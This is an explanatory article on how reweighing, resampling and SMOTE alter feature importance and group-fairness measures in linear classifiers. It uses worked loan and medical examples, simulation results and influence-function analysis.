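# How changing the training data shifts feature importance in linear classifiers, and whether the result is fairer

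## Linear classifiers, feature importance and group fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people, such as women and men, alike. Much of the field concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes after training on past cases with known outcomes. A bank, for example, may use one to decide which loan applicants to accept. If the past cases contain a difference between groups, the classifier tends to reproduce it. One family of remedies changes only the training data. An analyst may give some past cases more influence, copy or drop cases, or create new ones, and then train the classifier as usual.

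The effect of changing a linear classifier's training data can be seen in its feature importances, one number for each feature. Some researchers have taken a smaller number for "sex" or "race" as a sign of a fairer model. Whether they are right depends on what the numbers measure and how fairness is defined.

### Logistic regression and the support vector machine

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the products and decides by whether the sum passes a threshold. Take a bank that knows three things about each applicant: monthly income in thousands of euros, the number of late payments in the past year, and whether the applicant works part-time (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose training has produced this score, and the bank lends when it is above zero:

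score = 0.8 × income − 1.2 × late payments − 0.6 × part-time − 1.0

An applicant who earns 3,000 euros, paid late once and works part-time scores 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and gets no loan. The same person in full-time work would score 0.2 and get one. The last term, −1.0, is the intercept, which shifts everybody's score by the same amount.

Logistic regression treats the score as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of repayment (the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default). A score of −0.4 corresponds to a 40 per cent chance of repayment and a score of 0.2 to 55 per cent. Each coefficient is a change in log-odds, so part-time work multiplies the odds of repayment by e^−0.6, or about 0.55. Training chooses the coefficients to minimise the total log loss, which for each past case is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.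 For a borrower with a score of −0.4, the loss is 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if not. The loss is never zero, so every training example affects the coefficients at least slightly.

The support vector machine (SVM) works without probabilities. It codes the two outcomes as y = +1 and y = −1 and looks for a boundary with a wide margin, the strip in which scores lie between −1 and +1. The width of that strip is 2 divided by the length of the coefficient vector, so a wide margin means small coefficients. Training minimises the sum of the hinge losses, max(0, 1 − y × score), plus a penalty on the squared coefficients, which favours a wide margin. A borrower who repaid (y = +1) and scores 0.2 is on the right side of the boundary but inside the margin, and so has a loss of 0.8, while one who repaid and scores 1.5 has a loss of zero. Borrowers who sit safely beyond the margin have no influence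 on the result, even if they are given extra weight. A change to the training data can therefore alter the result only if it affects borderline or misclassified cases, or creates new ones.

### What importance measures

The simplest measure of feature importance is the size of the coefficient, but raw coefficients depend on units. In the loan score, late payments have the largest coefficient, 1.2 against 0.8 for income. If income has a standard deviation of 1.5 (thousand euros) and late payments one of 0.5, a typical difference in income moves the score by 1.2, and a typical difference in late payments moves it by only 0.6. Analysts therefore standardise the features, dividing each by its standard deviation, before comparing coefficients. A standardised coefficient measures how far a feature typically moves the score, but not whether that movement improves the predictions.

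Permutation importance depends on the data as well as the model. It measures how much worse the model performs when one feature is shuffled among the people in the data, which breaks the feature's link to their outcomes. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as the expected loss after shuffling divided by the original loss, so a value of 2 means that the loss doubles and 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. Other researchers use the drop in accuracy instead. If a quarter of applicants work part-time, shuffling that column changes the entry for about 37 per cent of them and moves their scores by 0.6. Log loss reflects all of those movements, but accuracy reflects only the ones that cross the threshold.

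Fisher and colleagues also point out that many models may predict almost equally well while relying on quite different features. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all such models. This matters when comparing models before and after a change to the data, because a feature's importance might change a lot while prediction quality barely changes.

The third measure comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who cooperated to earn it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on it, with features as the players. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals a person's features one at a time, and records how much each feature changes the expected prediction. It then averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. These averages add up exactly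 to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction.

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the mean, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) prove in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Suppose the bank's applicants earn 2,500 euros and have 0.3 late payments on average, and 25 per cent of them work part-time. The average score is then 0.49. For the refused applicant above, income contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, the late payment −1.2 × 0.7 = −0.84, and part-time work −0.6 × 0.75 = −0.45. These contributions add up to −0.89, the difference between the average score and the applicant's score of −0.40. In a logistic regression, the formula is exact for the log-odds but not for probabilities.

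Each Shapley value applies to one person. To rank features for a whole model, *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (Cesaro and Cozman, 2019) averages the absolute values over everyone, a common choice. For part-time work, the mean is 0.225. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the mean would be the same if part-time work raised the score instead of lowering it.

Altering the training data can change a feature's measured importance even when the model's decisions stay the same. Suppose oversampling raises the share of part-time workers from 25 to 50 per cent, but the coefficient stays at −0.6 and the decisions are unchanged. The size of the standardised coefficient still rises from 0.26 to 0.30, and the mean absolute Shapley value from 0.225 to 0.30, because the feature now varies more. A valid comparison has to compute importance for both models on the same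 unaltered data.

The other weak point is the assumption that features are independent. Aas and colleagues warn that explanations based on this assumption may be very wrong when features are correlated, even for a simple linear model. Features are normally correlated in fairness problems.

### Protected attributes, proxies and two gaps

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The bank's score does not use one. But suppose 40 per cent of the women who apply and 15 per cent of the men work part-time. Part-time work then lowers women's average score by 0.24 and men's by 0.09. A feature that carries information about a protected attribute in this way is called a proxy.

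Deleting the column for sex is a weak remedy because other features can act as proxies that predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2024) make the same objection in their survey, *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models*. The law sometimes covers proxies too. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, cite Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also covers unfavourable treatment based on a characteristic that generally goes with a person's sex.

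Measuring how groups fare requires comparing decisions with outcomes. The invented table below shows whether 1,000 past borrowers repaid and what a classifier would have decided about them.

| Group and outcome | Borrowers | Classifier approves | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 480 | 432 | 90% |
| Men who defaulted | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Women who repaid | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Women who defaulted | 200 | 60 | 30% |

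The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. Here, that is the share who repaid, which was 480 of 600 men (80 per cent) and 200 of 400 women (50 per cent). "Positive" means only the class coded as 1. In crime data, it often stands for a new arrest.

The demographic parity difference compares groups' rates of positive predictions and ignores the true outcomes. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, defines it as the highest group rate minus the lowest, so zero means perfect parity. The classifier approves 480 of 600 men (0.80) and 200 of 400 women (0.50), so the difference is 0.30.

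The equalized odds difference compares the groups' approval rates among people with the same outcome. Among those who repaid, the approval rate (the true positive rate) is 90 per cent for men and 70 per cent for women, a gap of 0.20. Among those who defaulted, the approval rate (the false positive rate) is 40 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women, a gap of 0.10. Fairlearn reports the larger gap, 0.20. Some papers, including *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025), average the two gaps instead, which would give 0.15 on this table. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the metrics have similar names.

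The two measures can conflict. A classifier that made no mistakes would approve exactly the people who repaid, 80 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. Its equalized odds difference would be zero, but its demographic parity difference would be 0.30. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. They add that a bank could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other. Equalized odds is stricter than demographic parity only when base rates are equal, although Fairlearn describes it as the stricter of the two. With a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent in both groups, the bank in the table would satisfy equalized odds but approve 78 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women.

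Equalized odds assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If past loan officers or police officers treated the groups differently, and the labels reflect this, equal error rates measured against those labels may hide the unfairness. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels, but it also loses whatever real information they contain.

### Weights, copies and synthetic examples

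The most direct way to change the training data is to give each past case, such as a borrower, an example weight. Training then minimises the weighted sum of the losses, which has a different minimum, so the coefficients shift. For logistic regression and the SVM, giving a borrower a weight of 2 is the same as adding an identical copy to the data, and a weight of zero is the same as removing the borrower. Duplication and removal are therefore forms of weighting, except that picking the copies at random makes the result vary by chance.

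Kamiran and Calders proposed a particular set of weights under the name reweighing. For group a and label y, the weight is

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. In the loan table 60 per cent of the borrowers are men and 68 per cent of all borrowers repaid, which gives four weights:

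- men who repaid: 0.60 × 0.68 / 0.48 = 0.85
- men who defaulted: 0.60 × 0.32 / 0.12 = 1.60
- women who repaid: 0.40 × 0.68 / 0.20 = 1.36
- women who defaulted: 0.40 × 0.32 / 0.20 = 0.64

After weighting, the 480 men who repaid count as 408 and the 120 who defaulted as 192. The women count as 272 who repaid and 128 who defaulted. Each group keeps its size, and both now have a repayment rate of 68 per cent. Reweighing removes the association between sex and repayment by adjusting the weights of both men and women. Men who defaulted get the largest weight because they are the rarest combination compared with the number expected if sex and repayment were unrelated. In Kamiran and Calders's ten-person hiring example, the one rejected man gets a weight of 2.

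Reweighing produces demographic parity in the training data by construction, but this guarantees nothing about the trained classifier's decisions. It is also not designed to achieve equalized odds. If the bank approved 68 per cent of each group, choosing as accurately as possible, it would approve 408 of the 480 men who repaid and none of the men who defaulted. It would also approve all 200 women who repaid and 72 of the 200 women who defaulted. The demographic parity difference would fall from 0.30 to zero, but the equalized odds difference would rise from 0.20 to 0.36.

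For learning methods that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders offer two sampling schemes with the same target sizes. Uniform sampling duplicates or leaves out cases at random within each of the four combinations of group and label. Preferential sampling ranks the cases by their estimated probability of a positive label, then duplicates and removes those nearest the decision boundary, on the theory that discrimination matters most for borderline people. Because preferential sampling also depends on the feature values, it could move the coefficients differently from the plain weights.

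SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, adds cases that nobody observed. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, designed it for data in which one class is rare. For each example of the rare class the procedure finds its five nearest neighbours in that class, picks one at random, and places a new example at a random point on the line between the two:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

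Suppose a part-time worker earns 2,000 euros and paid late once, while a full-time neighbour earns 3,000 euros and always paid on time. With λ = 0.3, the synthetic borrower earns 2,300 euros, with 0.7 late payments and a value of 0.7 for part-time work. A fraction has no meaning for a yes-or-no feature, and the original paper includes a variant for data with both numeric and categorical features. Sex and race also become fractions if an analyst leaves those columns in and applies the plain formula. Fairness researchers adapt the method by oversampling a combination of group and label, such as women who repaid, instead of a rare class.

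The original argument for SMOTE does not easily apply to linear classifiers. Chawla and colleagues observed that copying rare examples makes a decision tree form small, overly specific regions around them, and that synthetic examples widen those regions. A linear classifier has no such regions, only one straight boundary. The SMOTE experiments used a decision tree, a rule learner and naive Bayes, but not logistic regression or an SVM.

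Later evidence on SMOTE is mixed. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed 76 papers and found that when the inventors of new variants published comparisons with plain SMOTE, the variants won 79 per cent of those that had a winner. Independent studies found smaller gains when the competing model was strong and its threshold was tuned. They also found that resampling damages calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37 per cent of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting off the test set, which can put synthetic copies of test cases in the training data and make the results look better than they are.

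### Three standard datasets

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the datasets used in more than 500 articles and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a more recent survey of software engineering research, also found that these three were the most used.

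The Adult dataset describes respondents to the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Fabris and colleagues consider the task contrived and note that accuracy and fairness are both very sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 threshold.

German Credit describes people who received a loan from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, with a label for whether they paid every instalment on time. Nobody can recover their sex from it, because the same code covers men who were single and women who were married, separated or divorced.

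The COMPAS dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk-assessment tool of the same name scored in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict whether a defendant reoffends within two years. The label records a new arrest, so it also reflects where and whom the police arrest.

The coding error in German Credit's supposed sex column has been public since 2019, but researchers still use the column. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026), for example, uses sex as the protected attribute for that dataset. German Credit also has only 1,000 people, compared with 48,842 in Adult and 5,278 in COMPAS after the usual filtering, so its measured gaps are the noisiest. Results based on the sex column deserve little trust, and age is a safer choice of protected attribute.

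All three datasets have unequal base rates. Oldfield and colleagues measured gaps of 19.5 percentage points in Adult, 13.5 in COMPAS and 7.5 in German Credit, and reweighing reduced each gap to zero in the training data. In logistic regressions they trained on Adult, reweighing moved most of the fairness measures closer to zero across a range of thresholds, with similar balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). However, the average of the two equalized odds gaps still fluctuated.

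### Does importance track treatment?

Feature importance and group fairness describe different things. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion such as equalized odds "oblivious" because it depends only on group, outcome and prediction. It ignores the features and the form of the model, on which feature importance depends. If the bank had recorded part-time work in two identical columns, a coefficient of −0.6 on the first alone would yield the same decisions for every applicant as a coefficient of −0.3 on each. The fairness measures would be the same in both cases, but the importance of the first column would be halved in the second.

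A fall in a protected attribute's importance can therefore mislead, especially when a proxy takes its place. It might still be a useful sign of fairness in practice, since changing the training data usually shifts the coefficients and the decisions together. Cesaro and Cozman wrote in 2019 that they knew of no study that had checked whether gaps in approval rates and error rates also shrink when reweighting, duplicating or synthesising training examples lowers the importance of sex, race or age.

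## Reweighing a logistic regression when the true coefficients are known

Researchers working with real data rarely know which coefficients a model should have. If reweighing lowers the coefficient on sex in a credit model, they cannot tell from the data alone whether the old value reflected prejudice in the labels or a real difference in risk. A simulation avoids this problem because the researchers choose the coefficients and generate the labels from them.

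### A simulated medical classifier

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a classifier that predicts a fairly rare medical event. Each simulated person belonged to group A or group B and had three other features, whose values did not depend on group. A logistic model turned group and features into a probability of the event. The coefficients on the three features were −0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, and the intercept gave group B a base rate of 10 per cent. The coefficient on belonging to group A was −0.7, 0 or +0.7, which gave that group a base rate of 7, 10 or 13.5 per cent. Group A made up 20 or 50 per cent of the population, so there were six conditions.

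In each of 3,000 repetitions, the researchers simulated 10,000 people per condition. They trained classifiers on 7,000 of them, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, and tested on the other 3,000. They kept the group column in the model and used a predicted probability of 50 per cent as the threshold for a positive prediction. The main outcome was the false negative rate, the share of people with the event whom the classifier misses (one minus the true positive rate).

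When the two base rates were equal, reweighing changed almost nothing. When they differed, it roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, for example from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when group A had the higher base rate. It also narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but partly because the model missed more positive cases in the group with the higher base rate.

| Group with the higher base rate | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowed gap due to this rise |
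|---|---|---|---|
| Minority of 20% (13.5% against 10%) | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| Half the population (13.5% against 10%) | 3.6 points | 48 | 42% |
| Half the population (10% against 7%) | 5.3 points | 53 | 42% |
| Majority of 80% (10% against 7%) | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

In the worst case, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but most of that came from this rise, and only about 2 points came from better detection in the majority. The results were much better when the minority had the lower base rate, with its false negative rate falling by 11.2 points and the majority's rising by 2.0.

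Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points in every condition. The published rates imply that reweighing removed about 154 positive predictions per 10,000 members of the higher-rate minority. Of these, 82 were correct and about 72 were false alarms, so removing them had little net effect on accuracy. People close to a 50 per cent threshold are about as likely to have the event as not, so reclassifying them changes accuracy little. The total number of missed cases hardly changed either. Among 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 belong to the minority, the classifier missed about 16 more cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority.

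The change is nearly invisible partly because of the threshold, and the study used only one. At a threshold of 20 per cent, people near the threshold would have a one-in-five chance of the event. Each extra missed case would come with about four fewer false alarms, so accuracy would appear to improve in the group whose scores fell.

Ionescu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with a penalised logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. Across all six classifiers, reweighing raised the false negative rate of the higher-rate minority by 3.9 to 6.2 points. In that condition, the decision tree had almost no gap in false negative rates before reweighing, which created a gap of 4.3 points to the minority's disadvantage.

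### Why reweighing shifts the log-odds

For logistic regression, the effect of reweighing has an exact formula. It follows from Bayes' rule, by an argument that *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) sets out for samples in which some cases are more likely to be included than others. Sampling this way has the same effect as weighting the examples.

Consider people with features x in group a. In the original data, their odds of a positive label are P(Y=1 | x, a) / P(Y=0 | x, a). Reweighing multiplies the positive cases among them by w(a, 1) and the negative cases by w(a, 0), so the odds in the weighted data are

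[P(Y=1 | x, a) / P(Y=0 | x, a)] × [w(a, 1) / w(a, 0)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-odds of these people therefore move by ln[w(a, 1) / w(a, 0)], whatever their features. Each of Kamiran and Calders's weights is P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y), so P(a) cancels in the ratio, which leaves

w(a, 1) / w(a, 0) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] / [P(a, Y=1) / P(a, Y=0)]

The first bracket is the odds of a positive label in the whole population, and the second is the same odds within group a. Writing logit(p) for the log-odds of a probability p, the shift is

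logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1 | a)

In the loan table of the previous section, 68 per cent of all borrowers repaid, compared with 80 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. The formula gives a shift of 0.754 − 1.386 = −0.63 for every man and 0.754 − 0 = +0.75 for every woman. The weights give the same shifts, since ln(0.85 / 1.60) = −0.63 and ln(1.36 / 0.64) = 0.75.

Suppose the logistic regression includes the group column and is correctly specified, meaning that the true log-odds are a sum of coefficients times features. Reweighing adds one constant to the log-odds for men and another for women, so the log-odds keep the same form. The intercept and the group coefficient absorb the whole change, and every other coefficient, including those on proxies, stays the same. In the loan example, the intercept would fall by 0.63 and the coefficient on being a woman would rise by 1.39. This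 result holds when the sample is large and the model is trained without a penalty on the coefficients.

The formula also explains why reweighing shifts small groups more. The population's base rate is close to the larger group's, so the larger group shifts little. In the simulation, the shift for the higher-rate group was −0.26 when it was the minority, −0.16 or −0.18 when the groups were equal in size, and −0.07 when it was the majority.

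A constant shift does not change how the model ranks the members of a group, only how many of them clear the threshold. For the higher-rate minority, a shift of −0.26 has the same effect as keeping the original model and raising that group's threshold from 50 to about 57 per cent. The majority's threshold would drop to about 48 per cent. In this setting, reweighing is an indirect way of setting a threshold for each group, at values the analyst does not control. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that someone who wants equal false negative rates could set the group thresholds directly, a method that Hardt and colleagues proposed.

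### Weights that depend only on the label

Analysts often balance a dataset by label alone, for instance by giving the rare positive cases more weight until both classes count equally. The ratio of the two weights is then the same for everybody, so only the intercept changes. Epidemiologists have long relied on this when they compare patients with an equal number of healthy people, where the share of patients is artificial but the coefficients remain valid. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) states that discarding part of the common class likewise biases only the intercept, given enough data.

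Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, provide a good check on the formula, although they did not study fairness. They predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using training data with 518 malignant cases among 2,695 patients. Balancing the classes should raise everyone's log-odds by ln(2,177 / 518), or 1.44. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, the log-odds were too high by 1.32 to 1.50. The models ranked patients no better than before. Their AUC, the probability that a random patient with a malignant tumour scores higher than a random patient without one, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

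Balancing raised the share of malignant tumours that the model detected at a 50 per cent threshold from about 30 per cent to between 69 and 75 per cent. Lowering the unweighted model's threshold to 19 per cent had a similar effect. In the team's simulations, refitting the intercept alone removed the average overestimate. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) likewise reports that resampling worsened the predicted probabilities and barely changed AUC in several clinical prediction tasks.

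The formula fits SMOTE less well because SMOTE's synthetic cases change the distribution of features within the class as well as the size of the class. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, logistic regressions trained on SMOTE data gave probabilities that were too extreme. Changing the intercept cannot correct this because the fault is in the coefficients. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports a related problem in ensembles of decision trees, where the standard correction for undersampling failed after SMOTE.

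For feature importance, the consequence is that balancing the labels should leave a well-specified logistic regression's ranking of features alone. If the coefficient on sex falls substantially after such a step, the likely causes are sampling noise, a penalty, synthetic cases or a model that does not fit. (Support vector machines have no log-odds to shift, so the argument does not carry over to them.)

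### Where the group coefficient ends up

The difference between the two groups' shifts gives the change in the group coefficient. It is always minus the crude log odds ratio, which is the difference between the groups' log-odds before anyone takes other features into account. The original coefficient, by contrast, compares people from the two groups whose other features are equal. After reweighing, therefore,

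new group coefficient = difference at equal features − crude difference

Nothing in this formula pushes the coefficient to zero in general. It reaches zero only if the two differences happen to coincide.

Ionescu and colleagues report error rates rather than coefficients, but the coefficients can be worked out from their design. With base rates of 13.5 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in the other group, the crude difference in log-odds between the groups is −1.86 − (−2.20) = 0.34, so reweighing lowers the coefficient on group A from 0.70 to about 0.36. When group A has a base rate of 7 per cent instead, the coefficient goes from −0.70 to about −0.31. The crude difference is smaller in size than 0.70, even though the other features are independent of group, because odds ratios move towards one when they are averaged over people with very different risks.

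In this simulation, reweighing roughly halves both the group coefficient and the gap in positive predictions, so importance and treatment move together. But the size of the coefficient is a poor guide to how much the change affects the minority. With a 20 per cent minority, the group indicator has a standard deviation of 0.4, and its standardised coefficient falls from 0.28 to 0.14. The strongest of the other features has a standardised coefficient of about 4.8. Group membership is the least important feature before and after reweighing, yet this small change raises the minority's false negative rate by 6 points.

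### When a proxy carries the difference

The simulation contains no proxies for group, because the other features are independent of it. Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that clinical models often leave race out, so features correlated with race reflect the differences between groups instead. A small invented example shows what reweighing does in that case.

A city has two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. In group A, 80 per cent of people live in the north and 20 per cent in the south, and in group B the shares are reversed. District is therefore a proxy for ethnic group that is correct for 80 per cent of residents. A logistic regression predicts who has a lung condition.

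Suppose first that the condition depends only on group, affecting 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and that the analyst has left out the group column. In the north, the rate of the condition is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and in the south it is 0.36. The coefficient on living in the north is logit(0.54) − logit(0.36) = 0.160 + 0.575 = 0.736, even though district has no effect on the condition. Reweighing gives both groups a rate of 45 per cent. District was related to the condition only through group, so both districts now also have a rate of 45 per cent, and the coefficient drops to 0.

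Now suppose that the condition depends on district alone, perhaps because of polluted air, and affects 60 per cent of northerners and 30 per cent of southerners in both groups. Without the group column, the coefficient on the north is logit(0.6) − logit(0.3) = 1.253, which is the true effect. The condition affects 54 per cent of group A and 36 per cent of group B. Reweighing therefore assigns these weights:

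- group A with the condition: 0.45 / 0.54 = 0.833
- group A without it: 0.55 / 0.46 = 1.196
- group B with the condition: 0.45 / 0.36 = 1.250
- group B without it: 0.55 / 0.64 = 0.859

Among 1,000 residents, 240 people from group A and 60 from group B live in the north and have the condition. After reweighing, they count as 200 + 75 = 275 people. The northerners without the condition, 160 from group A and 40 from group B, count as 191.3 + 34.4 = 225.7. The log-odds of having the condition in the north are therefore ln(275 / 225.7) = 0.198. In the south, the weighted counts are 175 with the condition and 324.3 without, which gives log-odds of −0.617. The coefficient on the north is the difference, 0.198 + 0.617 = 0.815, which is about a third below the true effect.

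If the analyst includes the group column, the model is correctly specified and the earlier result applies. The coefficient on the north stays at 1.253. The group coefficient is 0 before reweighing, because group makes no difference among people in the same district, and −0.736 after.

The table gives all four versions. The last two columns compare groups A and B in the original population, first by average predicted risk and then by the share of positive predictions at a 50 per cent threshold.

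| Cause of the condition | Group column | Coefficient on the north | Coefficient on group A | Gap in average predicted risk | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | left out | 0.736 → 0 | none | 10.8 → 0 points | 60 → 0 points |
| Group | included | 0 → 0 | 1.253 → 0 | 30 → 0 points | 100 → 0 points |
| District | left out | 1.253 → 0.815 | none | 18 → 11.9 points | 60 → 60 points |
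| District | included | 1.253 → 1.253 | 0 → −0.736 | 18 → 1.1 points | 60 → 60 points |

An auditor who looked for a coefficient of zero on ethnicity would approve the last model before reweighing and object to it afterwards. Yet reweighing makes the groups' average predicted risks almost equal, by using ethnicity to offset the effect of district. For two northerners who both have a true risk of 60 per cent, the reweighed model predicts 51 per cent for the one from group A and 69 per cent for the one from group B. Whether that is fair depends on what the prediction is for. If a positive prediction brings treatment, the model now understates the need of every member of group A. It is therefore normal for reweighing to move a coefficient through zero and change its sign, and the same mechanism may contribute to the reversed sign of race in the Adult data after a fairness correction.

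The proxy's coefficient is no better as a guide. Without the group column, reweighing shrinks it both when the district only stands in for group and when the district causes the condition, so a fall in the coefficient does not show that the lost part was illegitimate. In the third row, the coefficient falls by a third but no decisions change, because northerners stay above the threshold and southerners below it. In the first row, the gap in decisions closes completely, but only because the model predicts a 45 per cent risk for everybody and detects no cases.

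### When the model does not fit

Fithian and Hastie regard correct specification as unattainable in most real applications. They illustrate the danger of misspecification with an invented disease. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10 per cent have a family history of the disease. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the logistic regression has no term for this interaction, so it estimates a single oatmeal coefficient for both groups.

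In the full population, the coefficient for oatmeal is 1.4, so oatmeal appears harmful. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it is −0.83, so oatmeal appears protective. The weights depended only on the label, so they should have changed only the intercept. The oatmeal coefficient also changed because a change in log-odds affects the fit most where probabilities are near one half. In the full population, only people with a family history have a high enough risk to affect the fit much. Balancing the sample raises everyone's log-odds, so the much larger group without a family history begins to dominate the fit.

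A similar reversal could happen to a protected attribute whose effect differs between groups, such as young and old applicants. Coefficients in real datasets can therefore move for two reasons at once: the data has shifted, and a badly fitting model now fits different people best. An analyst can look for the second reason by adding interaction terms and checking whether the proxies' coefficients still move.

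### Labels that undercount one group

The simulated labels are accurate, and the researchers' verdict on reweighing depends on that, as they illustrate with postpartum depression. If a minority truly has more cases and its records are complete, reweighing lowers its predicted risk and more cases go unnoticed. But if doctors screen or treat the minority less often, its recorded rate may be lower than its true rate, and raising its predicted risk may correct part of the error.

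Two studies of real patients show that the effect of reweighing depends heavily on the patient records. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, non-Hispanic White patients were among the least likely to screen positive. Compared with these patients, patients from racial and ethnic minorities had a positive prediction rate 23.8 percentage points higher in the unweighted models, and a missed-case rate 18.4 points lower. Reweighing cut both gaps to about 2 points. The study warns that this apparent success may perpetuate bias against minority patients, because reweighing lowers their predicted risk.

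*Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite difference at an academic medical centre that was preparing to use a logistic regression for the same purpose. The outcome there came from diagnosis codes and doctors' notes, and in 2019 the recorded rate among non-White patients was less than half that among White patients. The same formula lowers minority patients' scores in the first study but would raise them in the second. The direction depends on the recorded base rates, and a classifier cannot distinguish whether those rates reflect illness or access to care.

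The medical centre's results are also a reason not to expect the formula to hold exactly in practice. At a threshold of 30 per cent, the original model detected 95 per cent of the recorded cases in the 2019 data. A version with weights from the observed rates detected only 66 per cent, although its AUC was the same. The true positive rates of White and non-White patients remained within 6 points of each other, so both must have fallen. The shift cannot explain this, because it raises one group's log-odds whenever it lowers the other's. The paper is also inconsistent about whether race was still a feature in the weighted version. Liu and colleagues chose to remove race and retrain without weights, which kept detection at 94 per cent.

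### The pull of a single example

Reweighing gives everybody with the same group and label the same weight. Some newer methods choose a separate weight for each training example, and to do so they need to know how far one example moves the coefficients. For logistic regression, the effect of one extra unit of weight is approximately

change in coefficients ≈ H⁻¹ (y − p) x

Here x is the list of the person's features, with a 1 for the intercept, y is the label (1 or 0), and p is the predicted probability. H is the Hessian of the total loss, meaning its matrix of second derivatives, and equals the sum of p(1 − p) x xᵀ over all training examples. Statisticians have used this influence function since the 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into wider use in machine learning.

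Because of the term y − p, an example shifts the coefficients more when its predicted probability p is further from its label y. The Hessian measures how quickly the loss on the other examples rises as the coefficients move away from their fitted values. The loss rises slowly in directions where the data vary little, so a few people can easily change the coefficient on a rare feature.

In the city with the polluted north, adding one more northerner with the condition (y − p = 0.4) to the model without a group column raises the coefficient on the north by 0.0033. Adding one without it (y − p = −0.6) lowers the coefficient by 0.0050. If we multiply each of the 1,000 residents' influences by the change in that person's weight and add up the results, we predict that reweighing will lower the coefficient by 0.452. The exact calculation above gives a fall of 0.438. The approximation is good even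 though every weight changed, but it is slightly off because the formula describes infinitesimal changes and reweighing makes large ones.

Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, extended the calculation from coefficients to outcomes by estimating how each training example affects a measure of the fairness gap and the prediction loss on a validation set. A linear program then finds the smallest total reduction in weights that would close the gap without raising the loss. In most of their tests, which included logistic regressions on Adult and COMPAS, fairness improved without reducing accuracy. Kamiran and Calders's weights gave less stable results and sometimes widened the gap in true positive rates. On Adult, the influence formula's predictions were very accurate for removing single examples but less accurate for removing 250 at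 once. When base rates differ between groups, the method cannot achieve demographic parity without losing accuracy.

Other researchers have reweighted examples with different targets. *FairIF* (2022) solves for weights that equalise a performance measure between two groups. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds up each example's influence on the losses in each group, and looks for examples whose removal would help the disadvantaged group relative to the other. One version, Uniform, gives the same reduced weight to every example whose removal would lower the disadvantaged group's loss and raise the other group's. The other, Diverse, uses a linear program to give each harmful example its own weight between 0 and 1, with limits that protect predictive performance.

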